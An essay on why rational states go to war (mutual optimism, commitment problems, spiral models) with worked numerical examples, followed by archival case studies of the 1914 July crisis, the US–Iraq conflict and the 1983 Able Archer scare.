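When Russia ordered general mobilisation in July 1914, both its French allies and its German enemies celebrated, as Debs (2020) recounts in *Mutual Optimism and War, and the Strategic Tensions of the July Crisis*. One might expect each side's celebration to have worried the other, because a well-informed enemy that is eager to fight may know something its opponent doesn't.

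Fey and Ramsay (2007) illustrated this reasoning with dice in *Mutual Optimism and War*. Alice and Bob each roll a die, look only at their own, and decide whether to bet that theirs is higher. The bet goes ahead only if both agree, and each then pays a small fee. Alice rolls a 4 and thinks she is more likely to win than lose. But Bob would also need at least a 4 to agree, so she can at best tie. She should therefore bet only with a 5 or a 6, and so should Bob. But then a 5 can't win either. That leaves only sixes, and if both roll a 6, they tie and still pay the fee, so they never bet.

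Fey and Ramsay proved a similar result for war. They assumed that war happens only if both sides stand firm, and that either side can choose a settlement instead, on terms that don't depend on who gave way. Under these assumptions, mutual optimism never leads rational states to fight. The result holds even if leaders ignore some kinds of bad news. It can break down if the two sides start out with different beliefs that don't come from different information.

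Slantchev and Tarar, in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, objected that these assumptions let one side impose peace on the other. Suppose war is worth 25 to each side and the available settlement gives one side 80 and the other 20. The side that gets 20 would rather fight, but in Fey and Ramsay's setting its opponent can prevent the war just by choosing to negotiate. Real governments can't stop a dissatisfied neighbour that way. Slantchev and Tarar also argued that a crisis differs from a bet because states in a crisis have a reason to bluff. Alice has no reason to accept a bet on a low roll, so Bob learns something when she accepts, but a weak state has a reason to look ready for war, so its rival can't learn much from its confidence. In their own model, which works like the offer of 35 or 65 above, war breaks out exactly when both sides are optimistic.

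Fey and Ramsay replied that only one side in that model has private information about its strength, and that the other is "optimistic" only in the sense that it expects its offer to be accepted. In *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight* (2011), they dropped the assumption that both sides must choose war for it to occur, and studied cases in which either side can start one. They found that war and mutual optimism can each occur without the other. They compared this to an office shared by two students, where the light being on while both are there does not show that it takes two people to turn it on.

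Much of this dispute is about what should count as mutual optimism. Both pairs of scholars accept that private information can lead rational states to war, but they disagree about whether both sides can still be optimistic just before the fighting starts. In the example above, B learns from A's refusal that A is strong, and would now gladly offer 65 if it had another chance. Slantchev and Tarar showed that with three or more possible levels of strength, B could remain optimistic even after a refusal.

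If governments disagreed about their relative strength because of military secrets, rational leaders who met a stubborn rival should conclude that they are less likely to win than they had thought. Fearon wrote that he knew of no clear case of this in any international crisis, although leaders often revise their views of a rival's willingness to fight. He accepted that limits on reasoning might therefore explain disagreements about strength better than private information does. He had not searched systematically, and leaders may not write such thoughts down. Still, his concession carries some weight because he was arguing for rationalist explanations.

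### A promise that nobody can enforce

Two states can also go to war when they agree about everything, including each side's chance of winning. Suppose they are dividing something worth 100 in each of two periods, and the winner of a war keeps all of it from then on. War costs each side 10. One state is declining and would win with probability 0.7 now but only 0.3 later.

If the declining state attacks now, it can expect 0.7 × 200 − 10 = 130. If it waits, its rival can give it at most the full 100 in the first period. In the second period it could expect only 0.3 × 100 − 10 = 20 from a war, so its rival will offer it only 20. Peace is therefore worth at most 120, so the declining state attacks.

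The war leaves both sides worse off than a settlement would. The rising state can expect only 0.3 × 200 − 10 = 50 from fighting. Splitting the prize 70 to 30 in both periods would have given the declining state 140 and the rising state 60. The rising state would promise that split, but both sides know that once it has grown stronger, it will do better by cutting its rival's share to 20. This is a commitment problem, in which a settlement fails because one side cannot credibly promise to keep it later.

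The incentive to attack depends heavily on the size of the shift in power. If the declining state's later chance of winning were 0.5, peace would be worth up to 140 and that state would have no reason to attack. Raising the cost of war makes attacking less attractive, but it also lowers the value of waiting, because a costlier war weakens the declining state's threat to fight later. At a cost of 20, attacking is worth 120 and waiting at most 110. The cost would have to reach 40 before peace was as good as war.

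Fearon emphasised that the declining state in this type of war fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, whether or not it also fears an attack. He interpreted the 1991 Gulf War this way. If Iraq had gone on from Kuwait to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would have had great leverage over the price of oil, though it would not have invaded the United States.

Territory can create the same problem when it is a source of military strength. In 1939 Stalin demanded tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently because he thought he needed them to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they didn't trust him not to use the islands to press for more, and the Winter War followed. Both countries might have preferred a deal limited to the islands over war, but Stalin had no way to guarantee that he would stop there.

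### First strikes and Kydd's model of the spiral

A large advantage for whoever attacks first creates another commitment problem. In the earlier example, A had a 60 percent chance of winning a prize of 100. If that chance rises to 75 percent when A strikes first and falls to 45 percent when B does, A needs at least 65 to refrain from attacking, but B will give it at most 55. These are the same figures as in the example of mutual optimism, but now the two governments agree on every probability. Fearon doubted that the advantage was often large enough to cause a war on its own, since rivals with the same weapons usually live in peace for years. He thought it more often narrowed the bargaining range, making other problems harder to solve.

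The political scientist Andrew Kydd recast the spiral model as a game between unbiased states that are uncertain about each other. Each state is either greedy or interested only in security. It knows its own motives but not the other's, and it doesn't know how suspicious the other is of it. The states decide whether to build up their arms and whether to attack. In this model, two security-seeking states are in danger of war only if striking first brings an advantage.

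A simplified example shows how such a spiral can end in war. A security-seeking government thinks there is a 30 percent chance that its neighbour is greedy. Greedy states build up with probability 0.9. Half of security-seeking states are frightened enough to build up as well, and the rest are not. The neighbour builds up, so the probability that it is greedy is now

(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.27 / 0.62 ≈ 0.44.

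Suppose that peace is worth 100 to a government, a war in which it strikes first is worth 60, and a war in which it is attacked first is worth nothing. If greedy neighbours attack and others don't, the government should strike first whenever the chance that its neighbour is greedy is above 40 percent. It therefore attacks if it puts that chance at 44 percent, though it would have waited at 30 percent. If the neighbour was frightened rather than greedy, two states that wanted only to be safe are now at war. And if the neighbour might attack out of the same fear, waiting is even more dangerous than in this example.

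Unlike the leaders in Jervis's account, this government understands that its neighbour may have armed out of fear, but it can't tell whether that is what happened. Its suspicion is right on average, because 44 percent of the neighbours that build up are greedy. When a neighbour doesn't build up, the probability that it is greedy falls to 0.03 / 0.38, or about 8 percent. An unbiased government will therefore sometimes be tragically wrong about a peaceful neighbour, but it won't overestimate hostility across many cases. If governments did so consistently, as Levy and Jervis believe, Kydd's model could not explain the pattern without some added bias.

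### What a better-informed adviser could change

A good adviser could help most when mutual optimism comes from bias. Correcting one side may be enough. If A lowers its estimate from 75 percent to the true 60, it will accept 50, and B is already willing to offer 55. But when both sides are wrong, correcting only one can also prevent a settlement they would otherwise have reached. Suppose A puts its chance at 50 percent and B puts A's chance at 35. A will accept 40, B will offer up to 45, and they settle. If an adviser tells A that its real chance is 60 percent, A will demand at least 50, which B will refuse.

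Private information is harder to deal with, because the adviser has to find out what the rival is hiding. If B knew for certain whether A was strong, it would offer 65 if A was strong and 35 if A was weak, and there would be no war. But better information that still leaves B uncertain can make war more likely. Suppose B is 70 percent sure that A is strong, and therefore makes the safe offer of 65. It then receives intelligence that has a two-in-three chance of making it 80 percent sure and a one-in-three chance of making it only 50 percent sure. At 80 percent B still offers 65, but at 50 percent it risks war by offering 35. The chance of war rises from zero to one in six, even though B is better informed and, on average, better off.

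The declining state in the example attacks because it foresees its decline accurately, so an adviser has no error to correct. If the state had wrongly expected to stay strong, it could have found an acceptable settlement. Making the rising state's promise believable, or slowing its rise, might help. Fearon noted that a rising state may have an incentive to give away some of its new strength to avoid an attack, and that the great powers of classical European diplomacy sometimes let rivals make compensating gains for this reason. An adviser could help, however, when leaders exaggerate their decline. A state that believes its chance of winning later is 0.3, when it is really 0.5, will start a war that it would have done better to avoid.

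The cause of a war also affects how severe it becomes. Weisiger (2013), in *Logics of War*, argues that wars of mutual optimism tend to be limited, because at least one side soon learns from the fighting that it was wrong. Wars over commitment problems can last much longer, because fighting doesn't make promises more believable. He attributes the unusually long and deadly wars to commitment problems, and calculates that the 10 percent of interstate wars that were both long and intense account for 86 percent of battle deaths over the past two centuries. If he is right, correcting every misjudgment of military strength could prevent many wars but would not prevent most battle deaths. But Weisiger also finds false beliefs in the worst of these conflicts, in which a state refuses to negotiate with the enemy's government. They typically begin when a declining state attacks a rival that it wrongly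 believes to be hostile. The rival knows that it had no hostile intentions, so it takes the attacker's stated reason for a pretext and concludes that the attacker is aggressive by nature and will break any agreement.

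## Archival evidence on the outbreak of war in 1914

Germany in 1914 may have been a declining state of the kind Weisiger describes. Its generals expected Russia to be too strong to beat once it finished rearming in 1917, and many historians think they wanted to fight before then. Others think Europe's leaders frightened one another into a war that none of them had planned. Much of the theory grew out of this second account. Jervis also called the spiral model the "World War I model", and Lieber (2007), in *The New History of World War I*, traced the security dilemma and the spiral model largely to this case.

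The war attracted theorists partly because it was a disaster for most of the governments that entered it. In *New Light on 1914?* (2017), a forum with the historians Marc Trachtenberg and Stephen Schuker and the political scientist Dale Copeland, Jervis pointed out that nobody agonises over who was responsible for the Franco-Prussian War, which ended in a quick Prussian victory. The evidence is also unusually rich, because after 1918 governments published thousands of their secret papers, often to show that someone else had started the war. Scholars can therefore follow what leaders wrote almost hour by hour.

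### The July crisis

- **28 June 1914:** A Bosnian Serb kills Archduke Franz Ferdinand, heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, in Sarajevo.
- **5–6 July:** Germany promises to support its ally Austria-Hungary against Serbia.
- **23–25 July:** Austria-Hungary gives Serbia an ultimatum. Serbia accepts most of it, and Austria-Hungary rejects the reply.
- **25–26 July:** Russia, which backs Serbia, orders the first steps towards mobilising its army.
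- **28 July:** Austria-Hungary declares war on Serbia.
- **29–30 July:** Russia orders mobilisation against Austria-Hungary, and then a general mobilisation that also threatens Germany.
- **1–3 August:** Germany declares war on Russia and then on Russia's ally, France.
- **4 August:** German troops invade Belgium, and Britain declares war on Germany.

The fighting spread west because Germany planned to deal with Russia by first attacking France through Belgium. When Kaiser Wilhelm II asked at the last minute to attack only in the east, Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the General Staff, told him it was impossible to improvise the movement of a million men.

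### Measuring hostility in the documents

In the 1960s a group at Stanford University studied the 1914 crisis quantitatively rather than by selecting quotations. Holsti, Brody and North reasoned that heads of state, like everyone else, know the world only through their own nervous systems, so their perceptions and emotions are data. The group broke the published papers of Austria-Hungary, Britain, France, Germany and Russia into short statements about who was doing what to whom, and coders scored the statements for hostility. The group divided the crisis into twelve periods with roughly equal amounts of text, so the early periods cover many more days than the late ones.

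The group also rated how violent each side's actions were and compared these ratings with what the other side's leaders had written about them. German and Austro-Hungarian leaders saw more violence in the actions of Britain, France and Russia than the ratings warranted. British, French and Russian leaders tended to underestimate the violence of German and Austro-Hungarian actions.

Holsti (1965), in *The 1914 Case*, used the same archive to study stress. He compared messages from before and after 28 July to see whether leaders became more preoccupied with time, and whether they described their own options differently from their enemies'. Individual messages show this contrast. Wilhelm telegraphed the tsar that the tsar could still avert disaster. Sir Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, thought only Germany could restrain Austria-Hungary, while Wilhelm thought Britain could calm everything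 with a serious word to Paris and St Petersburg. Lebow (2014), in *What can international relations theory learn from the origins of World War I?*, similarly concluded from more recent histories that leaders exaggerated both the constraints on themselves and the freedom of others.

High hostility scores alone don't show misperception, because a government that sees hostility may be right. Comparing the scores with ratings of violence only partly solves this problem, because a mobilisation that kills nobody can still be the first step of an invasion, and a general may be right to find it alarming. Leaders also write for effect, although Holsti found that the most private documents, such as the Kaiser's marginal notes, gave much the same results as the rest. The group had almost no Serbian papers, and some important conversations left no record. Nobody has found minutes of the French and Russian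 leaders' meetings in St Petersburg in late July.

A larger problem is that 1914 is one crisis, and it ended in war. Holsti acknowledged that social scientists might reject his hypotheses if the same patterns turned up in only one crisis in ten. Winter (2003), in *Asymmetrical Perceptions of Power in Crises*, later tested for distortion more directly by examining how British and German newspapers and diplomats reported each side's statements. Their reports exaggerated the language of power in the other side's statements and toned it down in their own side's. Winter contrasted this with newspaper coverage of the Cuban missile crisis, which ended peacefully. Comparing accounts of the two sides' words, rather than guessing at their intentions, gives stronger evidence of bias than the hostility scores do, but biased reporting could accompany a war without causing it.

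### The short war

German Chancellor Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg called war a "brief storm". The Kaiser told departing troops that they would be home before the leaves fell, and the Bavarian ambassador in Berlin reported that the General Staff expected to defeat France within four weeks. Van Evera (1984) collected many such remarks in *The Cult of the Offensive*, and Jervis wrote that all the participants had expected a short war.

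Historians have become much more sceptical of the claim that leaders in 1914 expected a short war. Morgan-Owen (2025), in *Imagined War*, concludes that no country's leaders had a consensus that the war would be short. In mid-August 1914 Britain ordered warships that could not enter service before the middle of 1915, and it began raising an army that would take at least as long to train. Moltke had decided before the war not to invade the Netherlands, because he wanted a neutral "wind pipe" through which Germany could import supplies if the fighting dragged on. Even the phrase "over by Christmas" caught on as a reproach to British men who hadn't enlisted yet.

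Decisions about ships and supply routes are better evidence than a speech to departing soldiers. But the British orders came after the war began, so they are weaker evidence of what ministers expected in July. Moltke's decision is more telling, since it suggests that the man most responsible for Germany's plan for a quick victory knew it might fail.

Some of the disagreement comes from treating plans as forecasts. The National Interest's *The Great War* explains that planners thought the war would have to be short because nobody except the British believed a long one could be won. A general who believed this might plan a quick campaign without being confident that it would succeed. He might also persuade himself that it would, which is the motivated bias that Jervis suspected in leaders who despair of diplomacy. The documents don't clearly show which happened, and both may be true of the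 same man at different times.

### The advantage of attack

The evidence that many officers overrated attack is stronger. Machine guns, barbed wire and railways had made defence much easier, as the Boer War and the Russo-Japanese War had shown, yet every European power adopted an offensive doctrine between 1892 and 1913. Van Evera calls this the cult of the offensive. His best example is Ferdinand Foch, who later commanded the Allied armies and who used arithmetic to argue that better guns helped the attacker. Foch reasoned that if 2,000 men attack 1,000 and everyone fires once a minute, the attackers fire 1,000 more bullets a minute than the defenders. If everyone fires ten times a minute, the attackers fire 10,000 more.

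But the attackers still fire only twice as many bullets, and they have to cross open ground to reach men under cover. If cover makes each defender ten times harder to hit, the attackers will lose men five times as fast as the defenders, and faster guns will only bring their losses sooner.

Van Evera argues that this error made war more likely. It made conquest look easy and security scarce, so Germany thought it both could and must expand. It also made delay look dangerous. Joseph Joffre, the French commander, warned his cabinet that France would lose ten to twelve miles of territory for every 24 hours of delay in calling up reservists. In a related argument about French, German and Russian war planning, the political scientist Jack Snyder blamed much of the enthusiasm for attack on the general staffs' own interests and habits.

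Morgan-Owen disputes the simple version of this account. He argues that Joffre attacked to pin down German troops while Russia advanced in the east, and didn't expect the first battles to decide the war. An ally's needs can therefore make an offensive sensible even when defenders have the advantage on the battlefield. Russian planners favoured attack partly because their position in Poland was hard to defend. Lieber goes further and denies that German leaders attacked because they feared their enemies would move first. Snyder responded to this reading of the evidence in *Defensive Realism and the "New" History of World War I* (2008).

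Van Evera conceded that nobody can be certain why governments mobilised when they did. He inferred their motives from their earlier beliefs, their secrecy and the alarm they expressed about short delays. This is reasonable evidence that they cared about being first, but it doesn't show that they would have stayed at peace if they hadn't cared.

### British neutrality

German leaders had hoped for years that Britain would stay out of a continental war. In February 1914 Gottlieb von Jagow, who ran the German Foreign Office, predicted that the German fleet would make the British hesitate to defend France. When Grey warned on 29 July that Britain might have to intervene quickly if France was drawn in, the Kaiser wrote furiously that a net had been thrown over Germany's head.

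The German expectation that Britain would stay out of the war, usually counted among the clearest misperceptions of 1914, was a forecast about a government that hadn't made up its mind. The British cabinet spent most of July worrying about civil war in Ireland. On 1 August it refused to let Winston Churchill, who was in charge of the navy, call up the fleet reserves, though he did it anyway. A German who thought in mid-July that Britain would probably stay out made a wrong prediction without misreading any decision Britain had taken.

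Grey's warning is also a rough test of how much correcting a misperception could achieve. The prospect of fighting Britain seems to have changed Bethmann Hollweg's behaviour. On 30 July he urged Vienna to accept mediation and said that Germany and Austria-Hungary would otherwise bear a heavy responsibility. But Moltke was telegraphing Vienna to mobilise against Russia immediately, and Russia ordered general mobilisation the same day. A warning in early July might have worked better, though Jervis thinks Germany would probably have gone to war even if it had known it would have to fight Britain, France and Russia together.

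### Fear of the other side's plans

According to 1914-1918-Online's *July Crisis 1914*, every great-power government believed a major war was inevitable in the near future. Before the war, Bethmann Hollweg wondered whether to plant trees on his estate near Berlin, because he expected the Russians to be there in a few years. Sergei Sazonov, the Russian foreign minister, feared a German empire stretching from the Rhine to the Persian Gulf.

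Officials feigned some of this fear. Van Evera quotes Alfred von Kiderlen-Wächter, who ran the German Foreign Office in 1910, as admitting that neither France nor Britain wanted war and that nobody would start one if Germany didn't. But Van Evera argues that security mattered even where officials exaggerated the threat, because the public believed them and pushed the government towards confrontation.

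It is harder to say whether Germany was wrong to fear Russia. In the 2017 forum, Schuker objected that German leaders had no intelligence showing that a rearmed Russia would turn hostile. Jervis replied that their fears did not look unreasonable to a student of international politics. Even if Russia had no plan to attack in 1914, it might have used its greater strength later, and it could not credibly promise not to. Britain had the same difficulty judging Germany. The British diplomats Eyre Crowe and Thomas Sanderson debated German intentions at length before the war, and Jervis wrote that we still can't be sure which view was correct.

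### Did Germany choose the war?

In the 1960s the historian Fritz Fischer argued that Germany bore primary responsibility for the war and had wanted to dominate Europe. He placed great weight on a meeting on 8 December 1912 at which Moltke told the Kaiser that war was unavoidable and the sooner it came the better. According to Fischer, Bethmann Hollweg then came to support a pro-war policy and advised preparing the nation psychologically for a great war.

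Trachtenberg looked up the memorandum that Fischer cited as his source for the advice about preparing the nation. In it, the chancellor called the army's and navy's proposals "entirely unfeasible" at first glance and forbade any press campaign to promote them. Schuker answered that Fischer's readings are usually convincing and that much of Fischer's case survives. Trachtenberg's check weakens one of Fischer's claims, but it can't establish what German leaders wanted eighteen months later.

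Copeland argues that Germany's leaders preferred a European war to a local one against Serbia, because this might be their last chance to fight Russia on favourable terms. This is the commitment problem again, with Germany as the declining state. Trachtenberg agrees that Germany fought a preventive war, but he finds similar thinking among French and Russian leaders. Copeland replies that France and Russia would rather have kept the peace, and mobilised only because they correctly saw that war was days away. Lieber also thinks Germany provoked the war to dominate the continent, and that its leaders knew the war would almost certainly be long and bloody. Levy takes a middle position. According to Lindley and Schildkraut's *Is War Rational?*, he argues that many of the great powers wanted a limited war, but not one on the scale they got.

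Christopher Clark's *The Sleepwalkers* (2012) helped move opinion away from Fischer. It spread responsibility more widely and treated Austria-Hungary's grievances against Serbia as well founded. By 2014 the historian R. J. W. Evans judged that Fischer's thesis was almost dead. John Röhl, who defends the thesis, attributed the success of Clark's book in Germany to a popular longing for a guilt-free national past. That may explain the sales, but it does not rebut Clark's argument. Schroeder (2025), in *Prudence vs Recklessness*, notes that scholars have long agreed that Germany and Austria-Hungary initiated the crisis. They disagree about why the two powers did so.

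The argument continues. *The Origins of the First World War Reconsidered* (Martel, 2026), an edited volume, opens with a chapter on whether Germany was encircled by enemies or grasping at world power. Žukas (2026), in *A Neoclassical Realist Approach to the Recent Historiography*, complains that theorists of international relations still haven't properly absorbed the newer histories. A deliberate war also doesn't rule out misperception. If Copeland is right, Germany went to war on purpose, but it could still have been badly wrong about what Russia would do in 1917.

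### What correcting the errors could have changed

If Germany had known that Britain would fight, Bethmann Hollweg might have restrained Austria-Hungary earlier, since he tried to do so once he was warned. But Moltke's telegram shows that the chancellor wasn't the only one who mattered, and knowing Britain's intentions would have made little difference if the generals wanted war regardless.

Correcting the belief that attack had the advantage might have had a deeper effect. Leaders who understood the strength of defence would have had less reason to rush or to fear a stronger Russia. Van Evera thinks German expansion would no longer have seemed urgent or plausible. Jervis is more doubtful, because the Germans' sense that time was against them came only partly from their faith in the offensive. The correction would also have had to come years earlier, before the armies built their plans around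 attack. Officers could, however, have learned the strength of defence from evidence they already had, which was not true of the war's outcome.

Better knowledge of rivals' aims would have helped least if Germany was mainly worried about what Russia might want later. Even if the Germans had known that the tsar had no plans for war in 1914, they wouldn't have known what he or his successor would do with a larger army.

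Jervis's most confident claim is that the rulers of Germany, Austria-Hungary and Russia would have made concessions if they had known that the war would last four years and what its consequences would be. He concludes that in at least this sense misperception caused the war. He is probably right, since the war destroyed all three monarchies. But nobody could have known this in July 1914, and an adviser could at most have said that a long and ruinous war was likely. If Lieber and Morgan-Owen are right, many of the main decision-makers had already heard or given that warning and went ahead anyway.

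## Archival evidence from Iraq, the 1983 nuclear scare and Ukraine

One way to judge how much an error mattered is to ask what the leaders of 1914 would have done with better information. An error was necessary for a decision if the leader would have decided otherwise without it. It contributed if it made the decision more likely but the leader might well have made it anyway. It was incidental if it affected only when the war came, how it went or how much was lost. Even a huge error can be incidental. If a government expects to lose 1,000 soldiers and loses 50,000, but would have gone to war even expecting 50,000 deaths, its error didn't cause the war.

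Historians can apply this test with more confidence when they can read both sides' records. Many are available for the conflict between the United States and Iraq, somewhat fewer for the 1983 NATO exercise that supposedly almost started a nuclear war, and very few for Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

### How the United States and Iraq misread each other

The United States fought Iraq in 1991 and 2003 and clashed with it repeatedly in between. Duelfer and Dyson (2011) argue in *Chronic Misperception and International Conflict* that this conflict was not inevitable and that neither side would have chosen it if fully informed about the other. Charles Duelfer had been deputy head of the United Nations weapons inspections in the 1990s, and after the 2003 invasion he and his team questioned the leaders of Saddam Hussein's regime. Iraqi dissidents and the American military also seized millions of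 pages of the regime's records. The journalist Steve Coll sued the Defense Department in 2021 to see many of them and used them in *The Achilles Trap* (2024), which the historian Joseph Stieb reviewed in *The Icarus Trap* for War on the Rocks.

Saddam's suspicion of the United States was partly delusional and partly based on experience. He believed that Zionists controlled American policy. But in the mid-1980s, the United States did court Iraq while supplying arms and intelligence to Iran, with which Iraq was fighting a long war. Saddam called this a conspiracy against him.

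In 1990 Saddam underrated American resolve. He thought the United States looked tired and hesitant, and it never clearly warned him not to invade Kuwait. "If you didn't want me to go in, why didn't you tell me?" he later asked his interrogators. A prisoner has reasons to shift the blame, but there is some support for his complaint. When Secretary of State James Baker threatened to eliminate the regime if it used chemical or biological weapons against coalition troops, Saddam didn't use them. If a clear threat would also have kept him out of Kuwait, then his misjudgment of American resolve was necessary for the invasion. The comparison isn't exact, since a ruler gives up less by leaving weapons unused than by staying out of a country he wants. Saddam concluded from the war that his weapons had deterred the Americans from marching on to Baghdad, according to The National Interest's *Understanding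 Saddam*.

After the war, Iraq had to give up these weapons under inspection before the United Nations would lift its economic sanctions. Duelfer (2010) recalls that Saddam tried to end the sanctions while giving up as little as possible, at first handing over only the most obvious missiles and chemical weapons. When inspectors caught the Iraqis cheating, the regime destroyed weapons in secret and kept no records to prove it.

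*Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2020) describes the result as a trap for Iraq. Both continued denial and new admissions kept the sanctions in place. When Iraq revealed the extent of its biological weapons programme in 1995, for example, inspectors and American leaders became more convinced that it was hiding something else. American policy made the trap worse. President George H. W. Bush had declared that sanctions would stay until Saddam fell, which contradicted the Security Council resolution, and Bill Clinton kept this position despite some reservations. Saddam concluded that the sanctions would continue whether or not he let inspectors in.

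Saddam also had a reason to obstruct the inspectors even after the weapons were gone. In War on the Rocks' *The Iraq War's Intelligence Failures Are Still Misunderstood*, the historian Samuel Helfont explains that Saddam had entrusted the early concealment to the Special Security Organization, which also protected him from coups. He would have had to open the organization to inspectors to account for its past deceptions, and those inspectors worked with the intelligence services of the United States, which was trying to overthrow him. Analysts in Washington assumed that he refused because he still had weapons. In February 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell played intercepted messages to the United Nations in which Iraqi officials ordered a site cleansed before an inspection. Iraqi records later showed that the officials were worried about residue from a programme that had ended long before.

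Helfont points out that scholars have found no trace in the captured records of a bluff by Saddam to make Iran think he might still have the weapons. One Iraqi general called this supposed strategy "deterrence by doubt", but he later withdrew the claim, saying that Western media reports had influenced him. In private, Saddam told his officials the truth: "We have nothing; not even one screw." The bluff is a popular explanation, and it sounds plausible because Iraq did fear Iran. Rolf Ekeus, a former chief inspector, told the Carnegie Endowment that rivalry with Iran had inspired all of Iraq's prohibited programmes. But building weapons to use against Iran is different from bluffing about weapons that no longer exist.

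### The American estimate

Some of the American error came from a lack of information. After the inspectors left Iraq in 1998, Washington lost nearly all its knowledge of what was happening there. The presidential WMD Commission found failings at every stage of intelligence work, beginning with collection, since the United States had no embassy in Baghdad. Saddam, meanwhile, overestimated the CIA. Duelfer wrote in The Foreign Service Journal (2010) that Baghdad made critical decisions about the inspectors in 1998 assuming that the Americans already knew its weapons were gone.

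The error over the aluminium tubes was different, because the American government already had the expertise to correct it. Iraq had tried to buy tens of thousands of high-strength tubes, and the CIA concluded that they were for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium for a bomb. The Energy Department's centrifuge specialists thought the tubes were for artillery rockets, and the State Department's intelligence bureau also rejected the CIA's view. Most of the other agencies sided with the CIA in the National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002, and the administration publicly cited the tubes as evidence of a nuclear programme. Inspectors in Iraq then contradicted the CIA's conclusion, and investigators after the war agreed that the tubes were for rockets.

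In early 2003 the inspectors were also finding no significant weapons programmes, even at places the CIA had suggested. Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, warned against drawing conclusions from this in a totalitarian state. Whether she was right depends on how well one thinks such a state can hide weapons, because a search that would probably miss them is only weak evidence that they don't exist. Suppose an analyst is 90 percent sure that Iraq has weapons, and thinks each search would have a 30 percent chance of missing them. After three independent searches that find nothing, her estimate should fall to about 20 percent. If she thinks each search would have a 90 percent chance of missing them, it should fall only to about 87 percent.

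### Whether error caused the invasion

If George W. Bush had known for certain that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction, he would have lost his main public argument for war. Stieb accepts that this knowledge might have prevented the invasion, but he thinks misperception is only part of the explanation, because the administration had effectively decided on regime change before the inspectors returned in late 2002. Bush sent them back mainly to win support for a war, and made his final decision about a month into their work. Some officials wanted to show state sponsors of terrorism what the United States could do, and some, including Bush, hoped to establish democracy in the Middle East. Few members of Congress read the 2002 intelligence estimate.

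Earlier American leaders had made the same error without invading. Kenneth Pollack, who worked on Clinton's National Security Council, recalled in an essay on the Brookings website (2016) that the intelligence agencies had convinced the Clinton administration that Saddam was only years from a nuclear weapon. In *The Behavioral Revolution and International Relations* (2017), Hafner-Burton, Haggard and colleagues stress that Clinton and Bush had similar information, and attribute the war largely to differences in belief. But the attacks of 11 September 2001 came after Clinton left office, and may have changed how much risk Americans would tolerate as well as what they believed about Iraq.

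The false belief about weapons was therefore not enough to cause the war, though it was probably necessary for war in 2003. Without it, Bush would have struggled to persuade Congress, the public and his British ally. Correcting it would not necessarily have settled the dispute, because Saddam might have rebuilt his programmes once the sanctions ended, and he had no credible way to promise that he wouldn't. An administration preoccupied with that possibility would have faced a commitment problem even if it had known exactly what weapons Iraq had.

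The assumptions about the occupation are harder to classify. Bush's officials believed that Iraqis would greet the Americans as liberators and that democracy would flourish by itself. Hafner-Burton and colleagues call this motivated reasoning and argue that it both helped to cause the war and left the United States unprepared to rebuild the Iraqi state. It certainly raised the cost of the war, and it contributed to the decision to invade because expecting an easy occupation made an invasion more attractive. It was a necessary cause only if Bush would not have invaded had he expected years of fighting, and that can't be determined from records of how his officials planned the occupation.

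Saddam misjudged his own position until the end. He thought the Americans would not accept the casualties of a serious war and that France and Russia would protect him, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Saddam's Delusions*. In late 2002 he finally ordered full access for inspectors so that Bush would have no excuse to attack. Hafner-Burton and colleagues think he could still have avoided war by proving that he had disarmed. Stieb doubts that any proof would have satisfied Washington by then, because Americans would have treated a new disclosure as further evidence of deceit. If Stieb is right, Saddam's complacency in the last months made little difference, and Iraq's important errors were concealing weapons and destroying them without records in the early 1990s.

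### Able Archer 83

From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO headquarters rehearsed the move from conventional to nuclear war in an exercise called Able Archer 83. Relations with the Soviet Union were already very bad. On 1 September a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board, and the United States was about to deploy new missiles in Western Europe. Many writers believe that Soviet leaders thought the exercise was cover for a real attack and considered striking first. Studies of the security dilemma and deterrence often cite the episode.

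Most of the evidence for this goes back to one man, Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain. He said that on 8 or 9 November he saw an urgent telegram from Moscow reporting an alert at American bases. He connected the fear in Moscow to Project RYaN, a Soviet-bloc effort to detect preparations for a nuclear attack. Leonard Perroots, an American air force intelligence chief in Europe, noticed Soviet-bloc forces going on alert during the exercise and advised against raising American readiness. The Conversation's *How the world reached the brink of nuclear war* suggests that his restraint may have prevented an accidental war.

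Perroots later pressed the American government to look into the episode again, and a presidential advisory board did so in 1990. In its report, which the government released in 2015, the board criticised the intelligence agencies for playing down the danger. The agencies had concluded in 1984 that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of imminent war. But the board itself wrote only that Soviet military leaders "may have been seriously concerned" about a real attack, and admitted that the depth of their concern was hard to gauge.

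The historian Simon Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), used archives from the former Soviet bloc to argue that there was no such scare. Soviet-bloc intelligence had watched similar exercises in earlier years. An East German military report laid out Able Archer's script in advance and explained that the nuclear phase served the purposes of the exercise and did not reflect NATO's view of the international situation. Czechoslovak military intelligence wrote barely more than a page about the exercise. An East German spy at NATO headquarters reported no sign of preparations for war.

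RYaN was too undeveloped to alarm anyone. It was a research project on using computers to analyse intelligence, and its staff were still arguing about which signs of war to include. They considered full car parks at the White House, blood drives and the mass slaughter of livestock, and settled on a final list of 292 indicators only in 1986. A month before the exercise, the head of KGB foreign intelligence told the East Germans that the fundamental decisions about the project had not yet been made.

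Soviet forces did take some precautions. Some missile bases raised their alert level, but their officers heard that this was because of the national holiday on 7 November. According to Miles, the alert ended on 9 November, the day the exercise began simulating the use of nuclear weapons. A government that feared a disguised attack should have been most worried then. The Politburo, the Soviet Union's top decision-making body, discussed only domestic matters at its next meeting, on 15 November.

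This evidence has gaps. The KGB's archives remain largely closed, as does a British intelligence report on the exercise. Yuri Andropov, the Soviet leader, was governing from his sickbed, so an important conversation could have happened outside the Politburo. Retired generals may also prefer not to admit that they panicked. Miles replies that Andropov's guards recalled no emergency visits, and that many of those who deny the scare are people he would have summoned. The Politburo had also met without him after the airliner was shot down. These points make a secret debate about striking first very unlikely, but they don't rule out that some officers were frightened.

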